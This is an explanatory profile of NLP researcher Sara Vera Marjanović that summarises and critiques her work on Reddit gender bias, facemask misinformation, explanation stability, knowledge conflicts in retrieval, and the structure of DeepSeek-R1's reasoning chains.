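# Sara Vera Marjanović: doctoral research in Copenhagen and the DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology study

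## Education, early research and the route to a Copenhagen doctorate

Sara Vera Marjanović is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with programs that read and write human language. Marjanović began a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen in September 2023 and is best known for one paper, "DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology", which studies how DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reaches its answers. The model shows its working in full, and the study was an early attempt to examine that working systematically across a wide range of tasks. The paper has 17 authors, and Marjanović shares first authorship with Arkil Patel, a doctoral student in Montreal. Marjanović announced the preprint on the social network Bluesky on 1 April 2025, about ten weeks after DeepSeek released the model, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning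 Research* published the paper in January 2026.

Readers need four terms to follow the research. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge. If someone asks for the capital of Peru without supplying any other text, the model has to answer from this knowledge. Context is the text given to the model along with a question, such as a news article that a search engine has fetched. Context can contradict parametric knowledge. For example, a model whose training ended before an election may have the old office-holder in its weights, while an article in its context names the new one. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, is a language model trained to write out a long passage of working,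 called a reasoning chain, before its answer.

### From neuroscience to social data

Marjanović studied neuroscience before working on language models. Marjanović's first degree was a BSc in neuroscience at McGill University in Montreal (2012–2016), which included courses in computational neuroscience and computer science. A research grant paid for a summer of psychology at the University of British Columbia in 2015, and Marjanović also worked there as a research assistant in medicinal research.

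Marjanović moved into computing with an MSc in IT and Cognition at the University of Copenhagen (2019–2021), where courses ranged from machine learning and natural language processing to robotics. Two jobs overlapped with the degree and continued after it. As a data scientist at FocusWRX, a company in Denmark, Marjanović forecast users' stress from smartwatch heart-rate readings and Outlook data. From 2020 to 2022, Marjanović was also a research assistant at the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science on HOPE, a collaboration across several universities and disciplines on the social effects of the coronavirus pandemic. In 2021 HOPE won a Danish prize for institutions that uphold democracy and factual argument.

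Two studies came out of these years, one from the degree and one from HOPE. Both use a large collection of public posts to infer the attitudes of the people who wrote them.

### Gender bias towards politicians on Reddit

The first began as Marjanović's master's dissertation. Isabelle Augenstein, a Copenhagen professor of natural language processing, supervised it with Karolina Stańczak, then her doctoral student on a project about gender-biased language on social media. Augenstein's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the dissertation under the title "Finding the 'Gender' in 'Politics'". The three later turned it into a journal article.

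Earlier research on gender bias in political language had relied on messages addressed to politicians, as Stańczak explains in her doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). Such messages are unusual because their writers have chosen a target and may hope for a reaction. In *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, Marjanović, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022) instead studied what people write about politicians among themselves. They collected 10 million English-language comments from Reddit, a site made up of topic forums known as subreddits. Some subreddits have an open party-political leaning, which also allowed them to compare left with right.

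They looked for five kinds of bias. Coverage bias is a difference in how much discussion female and male politicians attract. Combinatorial bias concerns which politicians are mentioned together. Nominal bias concerns what commenters call a politician, and lexical bias concerns the words they choose to describe one. Sentimental bias concerns the feeling that the wording conveys and how much power, or dominance, it attributes to the person. They included so many kinds because sexism need not sound hostile. Benevolent sexism takes the form of apparently kind remarks, which a program that searched only for abuse would miss or even score as approval.

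Marjanović and colleagues found that coverage and sentiment pointed to equal public interest in male and female politicians, contrary to previous research. But commenters often called women by their first names and described them by their bodies, clothing or family, and they did not treat men the same way. The researchers interpret this as real interest in women that is less professional and less respectful. The gap was widest on far-right subreddits that Reddit has since banned, though differences also appeared on ordinary right-leaning and left-leaning ones.

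The result therefore depends on the choice of measure, which is the study's most useful lesson, whatever one thinks of Reddit. Anyone who had only counted the same 10 million comments and scored their tone would have reported something close to parity. The dataset is public, so others can try different measures.

Inferring attitudes from words is less certain. Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders both campaigned under their first names, and Clinton shares a surname with a former president, so some of the familiarity that first names seem to show may be branding or a need to tell two people apart. The comments also do not come from a representative sample of voters. Reddit's users choose to be there, and the few who write a great deal weigh more in any count than the many who only read. Because the study covers only comments, it cannot show whether they lose women votes or keep them from standing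 for office. Marjanović and her co-authors open with the difficulty of achieving equal representation for women and call implicit bias a likely cause. Their data show bias in one large body of conversation, which is compatible with that explanation but does not test it.

### Ridicule in the Danish facemask debate

The HOPE study dealt with a smaller body of text and depended more on human readers. *Ridiculing the "tinfoil hats"* (Johansen, Marjanović and colleagues), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in March 2022, examined how Danes responded to false claims about facemasks on Twitter. For the project, Marjanović computationally modelled how misinformation travelled through the network and what narratives it followed.

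The team gathered nearly 10,000 Danish-language tweets about facemasks and Covid-19 from February to November 2020. Coders sorted tweets by hand using a Danish-language guide dated 11 March 2021 (Johansen et al., *Codebook appendix*, 2022). Typical false claims were that masks are dangerous because they raise the wearer's carbon dioxide level, or that nobody needs a mask because the disease is made up.

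The University of Copenhagen (2022) reported that only 471 tweets, around five per cent of the total, had to do with misinformation. About three per cent of all the tweets spread it and about two per cent tried to reject it. (The university's announcement gives the second figure as "two per cent of the 471", but that would be nine tweets, too few to yield the percentages that follow.) Of the attempts at rejection, 28 per cent offered a counter-argument and 62 per cent ridiculed or stigmatised the person who had made the claim. The researchers had expected more counter-arguments.

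In their interpretation, a mocking tweet places its writer above the person mocked in social status but does not ease that person's worry about masks. The same five people published a companion article, *Misinformation, social status and ridicule*, in the Danish journal *Politica* in 2022. They again report that misinformation was limited and that irony and condescension often replaced fact-checking or dialogue.

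The percentages rest on small numbers. Two per cent of the collection is roughly 190 tweets, so the contrast is between about 120 tweets of mockery and about 50 of argument. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the article's summary overstates it by claiming that misinformation about facemasks "is not corrected through counter-arguments or fact-checking". More than a quarter of the replies counted did contain a counter-argument.

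The study leaves open whether the mockery does any harm. Counting tweets shows how people respond to a false claim, but not how the response affects the person who made it or the silent readers, some of whom may be put off the claim by seeing it laughed at. Finding out would require following those people over time or running an experiment. The setting is also unusual. In their *Supplemental methods information appendix* (2022), Johansen and colleagues describe Denmark as a country with high trust in government and in the media. Where trust is lower, both the amount of misinformation and the manner of the replies could be quite different. Official advice on masks also changed during these months. The Danish authorities did not recommend them to the general public in the spring of 2020 but required them on public transport by late August, so a tweet calling masks unnecessary conflicted with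 official advice more in October than in April.

### The doctorate

From 2022 to 2023 Marjanović worked as a consultant at Capgemini, an information technology firm, deploying forecasting systems for public-sector clients in Denmark. Marjanović began the doctoral fellowship in computer science in September 2023, with three supervisors. Christina Lioma and Maria Maistro work on information retrieval, the science behind search engines, and Augenstein works on natural language processing.

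The fellowship is part of two research projects on public life, ERRATUM and Algorithms, Data and Democracy. The University of Copenhagen funded ERRATUM, short for "Error and Accountability in Digitised Public Decision Making", with 1.73 million kroner from its Data+ programme, and Augenstein helped lead it. ERRATUM has the clearer connection with language models. If an authority uses a program to help decide a case, the citizen and the caseworker both need to be able to tell when the program is wrong, and the program's explanation of its decision helps them only if it is reliable.

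Augenstein lists the topic of the doctorate as "Trustworthy Machine Learning: Noise and Ambiguity in XAI". XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence, a family of methods for finding out why a model produced a given output. One common method scores each word of the input by how much it influenced the result. "Noise" refers to errors in the input, and "ambiguity" to questions with more than one defensible answer. The doctoral papers cover such cases, including conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and the text it is given.

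On McGill NLP's *People* page, Marjanović describes an interest in "interpretability within sensitive domains, like fact-checking and social bias", the two domains covered by the earlier facemask and Reddit articles. Before 2023, Marjanović used computational tools to study what people had written, but has since studied the tools themselves.

The Reddit work also mattered to Marjanović's later career in a more practical way. According to the University of Copenhagen's *PhD students* page, its doctoral programme lasts three years and includes a stay at another research institution, preferably abroad. Stańczak defended her thesis in Copenhagen in January 2024 and by March had joined the group of Siva Reddy, a professor at McGill. Reddy and Stańczak hosted Marjanović in Montreal in early 2025, on the visit that led to the DeepSeek-R1 study.

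Marjanović expected to graduate in April 2026. Marjanović's name does not appear in the department's list of completed theses, which runs to 21 May 2026, or in the faculty's calendar of defences from mid-July to late September, University of Copenhagen's *Q3-2026* (2026), as it stood on 18 August 2026. The undated staff list, the University of Copenhagen's *Employees in the Machine Learning Section*, gives Marjanović's title as PhD fellow and does not record the outcome of the doctorate. The title is weak evidence that the doctorate is unfinished, because the university is slow to update the list. Richard Michael, who defended in October 2025, is also listed as a PhD fellow.

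## Doctoral research on what language models know and how they use new information

Marjanović published three papers with Copenhagen colleagues during the doctorate. The three papers are about how a language model behaves when it is uncertain or when a text contradicts what it learned in training, and whether anyone can explain that behaviour. Both situations are common in practice, because documents contain typing errors and slang, facts change after a model's training ends, and a search engine may return passages that are only half relevant. All three papers tested small models that are now old.

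### Uncertainty and the quality of explanations

The explanations in the first paper are feature attributions, which are scores for how much each word influenced the model's output. If a model labels a film review as positive, we would expect "artful" and "intelligent" to have high scores and "the" to have a low one. But a tiny change to the input can change these scores a great deal, and someone looking at a single explanation can't easily tell whether to trust it. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) asked whether the model's uncertainty could serve as a warning. If high uncertainty went with poor explanations, users could discard the explanations of uncertain outputs.

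They made the models uncertain by damaging the input in seven ways. Two replaced whole words with a marker for a hidden or an unknown word. Three introduced spelling errors by adding an extra character, substituting a random one, or substituting one from a neighbouring key. The other two replaced words with synonyms or rewrote them in "l33t", internet slang that uses digits for letters. They damaged between 5 and 95 per cent of the words, either at random or starting with those that human annotators had marked as important or those to which the model was most sensitive.

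The five models (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT) classified film reviews and tweets as positive or negative, and posts as hate speech or not. The four attribution methods all use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by those numbers. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at points between a neutral input and the real one, SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and Guided Backpropagation ignores negative values.

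The researchers measured an explanation's plausibility by how well its highest-scoring words matched the ones people had marked. They also measured two kinds of uncertainty. Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the model's output probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's weights, and the researchers estimated it by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

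Epistemic uncertainty was a poor warning of implausible explanations. With damaged text included, its correlation with plausibility on film reviews was negative, as expected, ranging from −0.07 to −0.38. On tweets the correlation was positive, between 0.12 and 0.17, and on hate-speech posts it reached 0.45, or 0.57 for undamaged posts alone. These positive correlations mean that the explanations tended to agree with people better when the model was less certain.

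Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on noisy text, such as tweets, become better at identifying the important words when they are uncertain. This explanation is a guess, because they did not train one copy of a model on clean text and another on noisy text, and the datasets differ in more than their spelling. The film-review test also uses only 62 original sentences. The figures for OPT look doubtful because Guided Backpropagation and InputXGradient have identical correlations, to three decimals, in every comparison.

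An explanation that shifts after a small change to the input may be a more useful warning, because it can point to problems that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. L33t spelling cut BERT's accuracy steeply but barely raised its uncertainty, so the model was overconfident. With three of the four methods, l33t also changed the explanations more than synonyms did. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but not for GPT-2 or OPT.

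Plausibility has a well-known weakness as a standard, since an explanation can match the words people marked and still misrepresent what the model relied on. In support of the standard, the researchers found that accuracy fell more when they damaged the human-marked words first than when they started with the words chosen by gradient. So the marked words matter to the models on average, though this doesn't show that any single explanation is accurate. All five models have well under a billion weights, because gradient methods need a lot of computation on larger ones. Reasoning models offer a different kind of explanation, their written chain of reasoning, but Pal (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, urges caution in drawing new insights from it.

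### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

The usual remedy for outdated parametric knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents for the question and the model uses them to answer. This fails if the model still answers from its weights. Longpre and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, formalised conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and the documents it is given, and found that popular models relied too heavily on what they had memorised.

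A model's memory can also conflict with itself, since its training text may name several holders of one office or give rival accounts of one event. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether such intra-memory conflict makes a model harder to correct with a passage of text. Marjanović and Haeun Yu were equal first authors, and their co-authors were Pepa Atanasova and the three doctoral supervisors, Maistro, Lioma and Augenstein.

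The researchers collected 5,689 questions, most of them from an existing set built on Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit. They classed a fact as static if nobody had edited it (2,500 questions) and as temporal if people had edited it more than once (2,495). For disputed facts, they searched the articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial articles for places where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back, and used the two words as rival answers. They removed likely vandalism and near-synonyms, then had a language model write the questions and human annotators check them, which left 694. The annotators' agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that it is hard to say what counts as a real dispute.

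Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer and an altered copy that gives a different answer. The team tested Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models with about seven billion parameters on the questions, first without a passage and then with each of the two passages.

To measure conflict in memory they used semantic entropy, an existing measure of how far a model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question ten times with some randomness, and a second program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If an input *x* produces *V* groups, then

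$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p(g_v \mid x)$$

where *p*(*g*ᵥ | *x*) is the total probability of the answers in group *v*.

One of their example questions is "Who was the producer of Titanic?", and its passage names James Cameron. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the model, without the passage, gives "James Cameron" a probability of 0.4, "Cameron" 0.1 and "Jon Landau", who produced the film with Cameron, 0.3. The first two answers form one group with probability 0.5, and Landau forms another with 0.3. Semantic entropy is then −½(log 0.5 + log 0.3), or about 0.95. A model that produced only Cameron's name, with probability 0.9, would score about 0.11. (The study's real averages lie between 10 and 19. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it can be minute.)

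The second measure, the coherent persuasion score, is the paper's own. It estimates how far a passage *c* shifts the answers. The team sorts the answers given without the passage into *R* groups and those given with it into *U* groups, and then averages the difference between each group from before and each group from after:

$$CP(c) = \frac{1}{RU}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{U} D(P_i \,\|\, Q_j)$$

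Here *P*ᵢ is the average probability distribution over possible words for a group from before, and *Q*ⱼ is the average distribution for a group from after. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all the words. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

Now suppose the altered passage names Ridley Scott as the producer and only three names are possible. Without the passage, the probabilities of Cameron, Landau and Scott are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the Cameron group, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the Landau group. With the passage, all the answers are "Ridley Scott", and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The two divergences are 1.29 and 1.20, so the score is about 1.24.

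The same numbers show a flaw in the formula. If the passage had no effect and the same Cameron and Landau groups appeared again, the score would be 0.19 instead of zero, because the formula also compares Cameron with Landau. This slightly inflates the scores of passages about conflicted facts. Since the study found lower scores for facts expected to be conflicted, the flaw does not explain its result.

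The researchers also counted two outcomes, which the table gives as percentages. A case is "persuaded" if the model's answer changed to match the passage, and "stubborn" if the model gave the same answer with and without the passage, even though the passage contradicted it.

| Facts | Llama 2: persuaded / stubborn | Mistral: persuaded / stubborn | Qwen2: persuaded / stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4 / 6.2 | 70.5 / 5.4 | 61.5 / 6.9 |
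| Temporal | 61.0 / 9.4 | 51.6 / 7.0 | 44.8 / 7.5 |
| Disputed | 63.8 / 9.4 | 62.5 / 6.5 | 59.5 / 7.4 |

In all three models, passages changed the answers least often for temporal facts. For Llama 2, the number of edits to a fact had a correlation of −0.27 with the persuasion score, compared with 0.10 for the subject's popularity and nearly zero for semantic entropy. If this holds generally, retrieval is least effective for temporal facts, which are the ones people most need it for.

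Some of the data weaken that conclusion. Without a passage, the models answered only 7 to 13 per cent of the static and temporal questions correctly, so much of the "persuasion" must have filled a gap or replaced a wrong guess, which is easier than overturning something the model had learned well. The abstract also reports more intra-memory conflict for changeable facts, but the entropy figures only partly support this. Llama 2's average entropy was lower for temporal facts (17.4) than for static ones (17.7), and Qwen2's was about the same for disputed and static facts. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy reflects other things besides conflict.

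The last difficulty is that the study uses edits to stand for change over time. The question set it started from covers topics such as authors, capitals and genres, which seldom change, and an edit may instead correct a mistake or add a second producer. So although the pattern in the table is consistent, the study does not establish that conflict inside the model's memory causes it.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham (2026) looked inside four language models for such conflicts. They often arose and were resolved in the final layers, the last stages of the calculation, but no single mechanism handled them all. Pham could also change how a conflict was resolved by intervening in the calculation, though this worked markedly less well on real-world conflicts than on synthetic ones.

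### Real passages and synthetic ones

The third paper, *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024), examines the gap between real and synthetic conflicts. In many experiments on knowledge conflict, researchers create the passages themselves. CounterFact, a widely used dataset, fills in templates, so a "passage" may be one sentence that gives a person the wrong citizenship. ConflictQA uses a language model to write a longer, more convincing text for the wrong answer. The team compared both with passages that search engines return. Lovisa Hagström of Chalmers University of Technology led the team of eight, which included everyone who wrote the DYNAMICQA paper.

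Their dataset, DRUID, contains 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources. For each claim, the team searched Google and Bing, split the pages into paragraphs, and kept the highest-ranked ones, along with the fact-checker's summary. This produced 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Two paid annotators judged whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim, with fairly good agreement (0.71).

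Half of the automatically retrieved passages had no clear stance on the claim or too little information to judge it, whereas synthetic passages always have a clear stance and enough information. The real passages were also longer, more hedged, and less likely to name the people and places in the claim.

Conflicts with the model's memory were also less common in DRUID. The verdicts Llama 3.1 8B gave without evidence disagreed with 97 per cent of the supporting passages in CounterFact, 71 per cent of the refuting passages in ConflictQA and 58 per cent of the supporting passages in DRUID. These figures are only roughly comparable because they mix supporting and refuting evidence. The paper elsewhere calls knowledge conflicts "rare in retrieved data", which is too strong if more than half of the supporting passages contradict the model. A fairer claim is that many retrieved passages take no side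 and so cannot conflict with the model's verdict.

To measure how far a passage moves a verdict, the team devised the ACU score (for "accumulated context usage"). The model must answer True, False or None. For each answer *t*, the score takes the change in probability as a share of the change that was possible:

$$\Delta P(t) = \frac{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}{1 - P_{\text{without}}} \ \text{if it rises,} \qquad \frac{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{without}}} \ \text{if it falls}$$

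ACU is the average of the three values after reversing the sign for each answer whose probability should fall. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of False rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while True falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and None stays at 0.1. The values are 0.5, −0.6 and 0, so the score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. A negative score means the passage moved the model away from the position it supports, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion.

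On the synthetic datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B responded strongly to supporting passages and often showed repulsion when a passage refuted the claim. On DRUID, they rarely showed repulsion and responded more weakly to supporting passages. The researchers think the way the tests were built partly explains the difference. Llama 2 wrote the ConflictQA claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the supporting passages, so those passages resembled what a model would produce from memory. CounterFact's odd one-line statements were far less predictable to both models than normal text.

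Some of the stubbornness reported in earlier work may therefore come more from the tests than from the models. The criticism also applies to DYNAMICQA, whose altered passages are real Wikipedia text with one name swapped. They read naturally, but nobody wrote them to argue for the false answer, and their other sentences may still fit the true one.

No single property of a passage predicted well whether the models would use it. Length, similarity to the claim and references to outside sources all correlated only weakly with the score on DRUID. The models did respond more to refuting passages from fact-checking sites, perhaps because these are direct and discuss the exact claim. Because many properties vary together in real text, these correlations cannot show which ones influenced the models. The study also tested only two models, which behaved quite differently, and only on fact-checking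 in English.

### Newer models

Marjanović and colleagues expected the DYNAMICQA effects to be weaker in larger models. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment on a large scale, but Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested a related question on 18 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They phrased each of 3,462 false statements in 19 ways, and counted a model as accepting a statement only if it affirmed the falsehood and denied the truth. Larger models tended to follow the context less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less than those without that tuning.

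Such resistance is sensible when a model is told that London is the capital of France, but not when it is given news of an election. The test contained only falsehoods, so it did not cover the second case. Commands such as "Remember that…" and appeals to authority were among the more persuasive forms of wording, and reports of what somebody's brother believes were among the least. The result for authority seems to conflict with DRUID, where references to outside sources made little difference. Both findings may be right, because a controlled test can isolate an effect that other features of real passages obscure.

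DYNAMICQA and DRUID gave a model one passage at a time, whereas a search usually returns several that disagree. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such cases in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, including leading models of 2025 that have since been replaced. When the passages reflected different points in time, GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 68 per cent. When some passages contained misinformation, GPT-5 reached 62 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39 per cent. Problems that required reasoning from conflicting premises were the hardest, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet led with 44 per cent. Models also favoured the first passage. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised passages about different people or things that share a name, the first passage accounted for 69 per cent of the measured influence on the model.

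Simple remedies have not proved reliable. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein studied the problem again with Geert Heyman of Nokia Bell Labs, without Marjanović. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (Yu, Heyman and colleagues, 2026), they inserted extra text after the sentences of a passage, ranging from blank space to an explanation by a stronger model, and used DRUID as one of three test sets. Accuracy often rose, but sometimes only because the insertion shifted the model's answers in no consistent direction. For example, explanations from the stronger model raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on medical questions from 45.7 to 55.0 per cent. But they also turned right answers into wrong ones more often than random shifts of the same size would have, so the gain failed the team's test for real improvement.

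DRUID appeared in the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2025 annual meeting and was the latest paper in the association's online list for Marjanovic as of February 2026. The csauthors.net bibliography *Sara Marjanovic* adds one more item for 2025, the DeepSeek-R1 study. Both lists are incomplete because they omit the facemask articles. The DeepSeek-R1 study extended the work on knowledge conflict by giving false passages to a model that writes out its reasoning.

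## The Montreal collaboration and the anatomy of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lists what each of the 17 authors did and marks five as core contributors: Marjanović, Patel, Stańczak, Gaurav Kamath and Marius Mosbach. Siva Reddy initiated the study and conceived its framing. Marjanović and Stańczak, who had already worked together on the Reddit study, helped design and implement all the experiments and did the work for the section on the structure of the reasoning chains. Patel built the initial codebase and ran the experiments on chain length, long documents and misleading context. Marjanović also led the framing, writing and editing with Kamath and Mosbach.

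The others worked in small teams. Parishad BehnamGhader joined Patel on misleading context, and Austin Kraft joined Kamath on confusing sentences. Mehar Bhatia and Nicholas Meade tested safety, Aditi Khandelwal and Dongchan Shin compared languages and cultures, and Benno Krojer and Xing Han Lù asked the model for pictures made of text characters. Vaibhav Adlakha, Milad Aghajohari and Amirhossein Kazemnejad trained a small model to keep its reasoning to a set length. With so many teams, the group could study many topics within weeks of the model's release, but each study was small. The authors call their experiments initial investigations, and they used few examples partly because queries to DeepSeek-R1 were expensive.

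The announcement of 1 April 2025 came during a workshop at the Simons Institute in California. The workshop was part of a programme that Reddy co-organised, and IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, helped pay for researchers based in Canada to attend. Marjanović posted on 11 April that the paper was also on a public preprint server. The journal version, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2026), adds a comparison with two newer models.

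The study was possible because DeepSeek let users read the chains. OpenAI hid the chains of o1, an earlier reasoning model, so outsiders could study only its answers. The difference matters for knowledge conflict, the subject of Marjanović's earlier papers. In one test, a passage stated that veins carry blood away from the heart, and DeepSeek-R1 answered "away". From the answer alone, we might suppose that the model had no knowledge to the contrary. But in its chain, the model notes that the passage is wrong and then follows it anyway, on the grounds that the question is about the given text. (Whether a chain reflects what actually determines the answer is a separate question.)

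### Four stages

DeepSeek-R1 puts line breaks in its reasoning chains, but these do not reliably separate one thought from the next. Marjanović and colleagues therefore read chains by hand for recurring patterns and identified four stages. In one of their examples, a school problem, the model has to find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre.

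The chain begins with the problem definition, where the model restates the task, usually ending with a phrase such as "I need to find". In the bloom cycle that follows, the model splits the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. For the robe, it calculates two bolts of blue fibre and one of white, for a total of three.

The model could stop there, but it continues into reconstruction cycles, which reconsider something from the bloom cycle and often start with "Wait" or "Alternatively". It checks that "half that much" refers to the blue fibre, then tests whether the phrase could mean half of something else, and then half of the total. It gets three every time. The last stage, the final decision, contains a statement of confidence and the answer.

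Some reconstruction cycles are long and follow a new approach through to an answer, which the researchers call a "rebloom". Others are short, either because the model abandons a new idea halfway or because it goes back over one it has already examined. The researchers call going back over an idea "rumination", after the way a cow chews its cud.

All three occur in a harder problem, which asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together and rotations count as the same. In the bloom cycle, the model treats these three as a single block. The block and the five other people make six units, which can go around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can change places within the block in 3! = 6 ways. This gives the correct answer, 120 × 6 = 720.

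In the second cycle, the model fixes Pierre's seat instead. It puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, which allows two arrangements, and multiplies by the 120 ways to seat everyone else to get 240. The method is sound but incomplete, because Pierre could also sit at the left or right end of the trio. Each of those cases adds another 240, bringing the total to 720 again. The model omits these cases, then outputs a question about which of its two answers is right.

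In cycle 13, DeepSeek-R1 tries fixing other people's seats and gets 240 again (rumination). In cycle 18 it starts on a general formula and drops it (abandonment). In cycle 20 it fixes Pierre's seat again, seems to count the swap between Rosa and Thomas twice, and gets 480. The researchers label this cycle a rebloom, although it starts from the same idea as cycle 2, so telling a new approach from an old one is evidently a matter of judgement.

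Marjanović and colleagues compare the cycles to self-consistency sampling, which has a model solve a problem several times and takes the most common answer. But that technique depends on varied attempts, and rumination produces similar ones, sometimes repeated word for word. It is also unclear how the model chooses an answer when its cycles produce different ones.

### Labelling 400 chains

To test the taxonomy, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 400 chains, 100 from each of four tasks: maths problems, questions with a passage that might be false or irrelevant, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. GPT-4o's instructions contained the researchers' rules for each stage and three chains that people had labelled, including at least one from the same task. They then inspected the results.

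The time the model spent defining the problem and making its final decision varied little across tasks. The tasks differed mainly in how long it spent on reconstruction. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to get shorter, though occasionally one was long. Questions with passages were an exception. When the passage was irrelevant, the model gave an early answer and then deliberated at length over what the user wanted.

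Later research supports the idea that much of the reconstruction changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) split the reasoning chains of eight models at the first candidate answer, near the end of the bloom cycle. Most of what followed confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent of reflections corrected a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones.

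The labelling is a weak test of the taxonomy. The instructions specified to GPT-4o that every chain has exactly one definition, one bloom and one final step, so the four stages were bound to appear. The labelling can measure how much text falls into each stage, but that depends on where GPT-4o drew the boundaries. The researchers checked its work but don't report how often they agreed with it.

Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, did publish an agreement figure for a different scheme. This scheme, which comes from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and is unrelated to the bloom cycle, sorts steps by the kind of thinking involved, such as remembering, applying or evaluating. A language model labelled the steps, and two people independently labelled 1,633 of them. Their agreement with the model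 was high, at about 0.91. The check covered only the labels, because the model had already divided the traces into steps.

Their results are consistent with DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly returning to the question as it reasons. Of the seven models they tested on maths, it was the only one whose share of "understanding" steps, which interpret or paraphrase the problem, stayed high throughout the chain. In most of the others, that share fell sharply within the first fifth.

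### Other ways to divide a chain

A deeper objection is that people who read chains and name what they see may find what they expect. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, call manual inspection "inherently subjective" and derive their categories from the models' internal activity instead. They record this activity as a model produces each sentence, then train a small network to represent the sentences with a limited set of features, between 5 and 15 in the versions they chose. A language model then names each feature from sample sentences. When they retrained one of these networks five times from different random starting points, 93 per cent of the features matched from run to run.

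This makes the categories more repeatable, but it does not settle whether the four stages are right. The method classifies single sentences, whereas a bloom cycle may run for many paragraphs. It was also applied to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, not to DeepSeek-R1 itself. Venhoff and colleagues still use the Thoughtology study's idea of reasoning as a set of building blocks, such as checking a result or going back a step.

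Another approach is to borrow categories that predate reasoning models. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a theory that Alan Schoenfeld developed from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar maths problems. The theory has six kinds of episode: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore and verify. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) extends the scheme to many models, labelling their reasoning sentence by sentence. These categories were not fitted to DeepSeek-R1, though they may suit maths better than a request for harmful information.

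Reconstruction is the category that most needs dividing, because it covers both checking a sum and starting afresh. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) separates, among other things, a check for errors, a "what if" and a change of strategy, and argues that merging different processes can make each one harder to understand. Marjanović and colleagues similarly distinguish reblooms, ruminations and abandonments in their discussion, but they instructed GPT-4o to give all three the same label. Readers can therefore use the 400 labelled chains to measure the amount of reconstruction, but not the share of it that was rumination.

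Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to divide reasoning chains. The visualisation tool *ReTrace* (2025) uses four phases that closely match those of the Thoughtology study, though its third, "Iterative Refinement & Verification", can be empty. *TRACES* (2026) wrongly states that no taxonomy of reasoning steps exists, and builds one from labels that GPT-4o-mini gave to 6,897 steps.

### Measuring rumination

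Marjanović and colleagues also wanted to put a number on rumination, and they used two measures. The first is the share of five-word sequences in a chain that are repeats. The second is lexical diversity, which is low when a text keeps using the same words:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{-\sum_{w} p_w \log_2 p_w}{\log_2 N}$$

Here *p*ᵥᵥ is the word *w*'s share of the text, and *N* is the number of words in the text. The numerator is the entropy of the words, which measures how evenly the text uses them. The denominator is the highest entropy possible at that length, so a text that never repeats a word scores 1.

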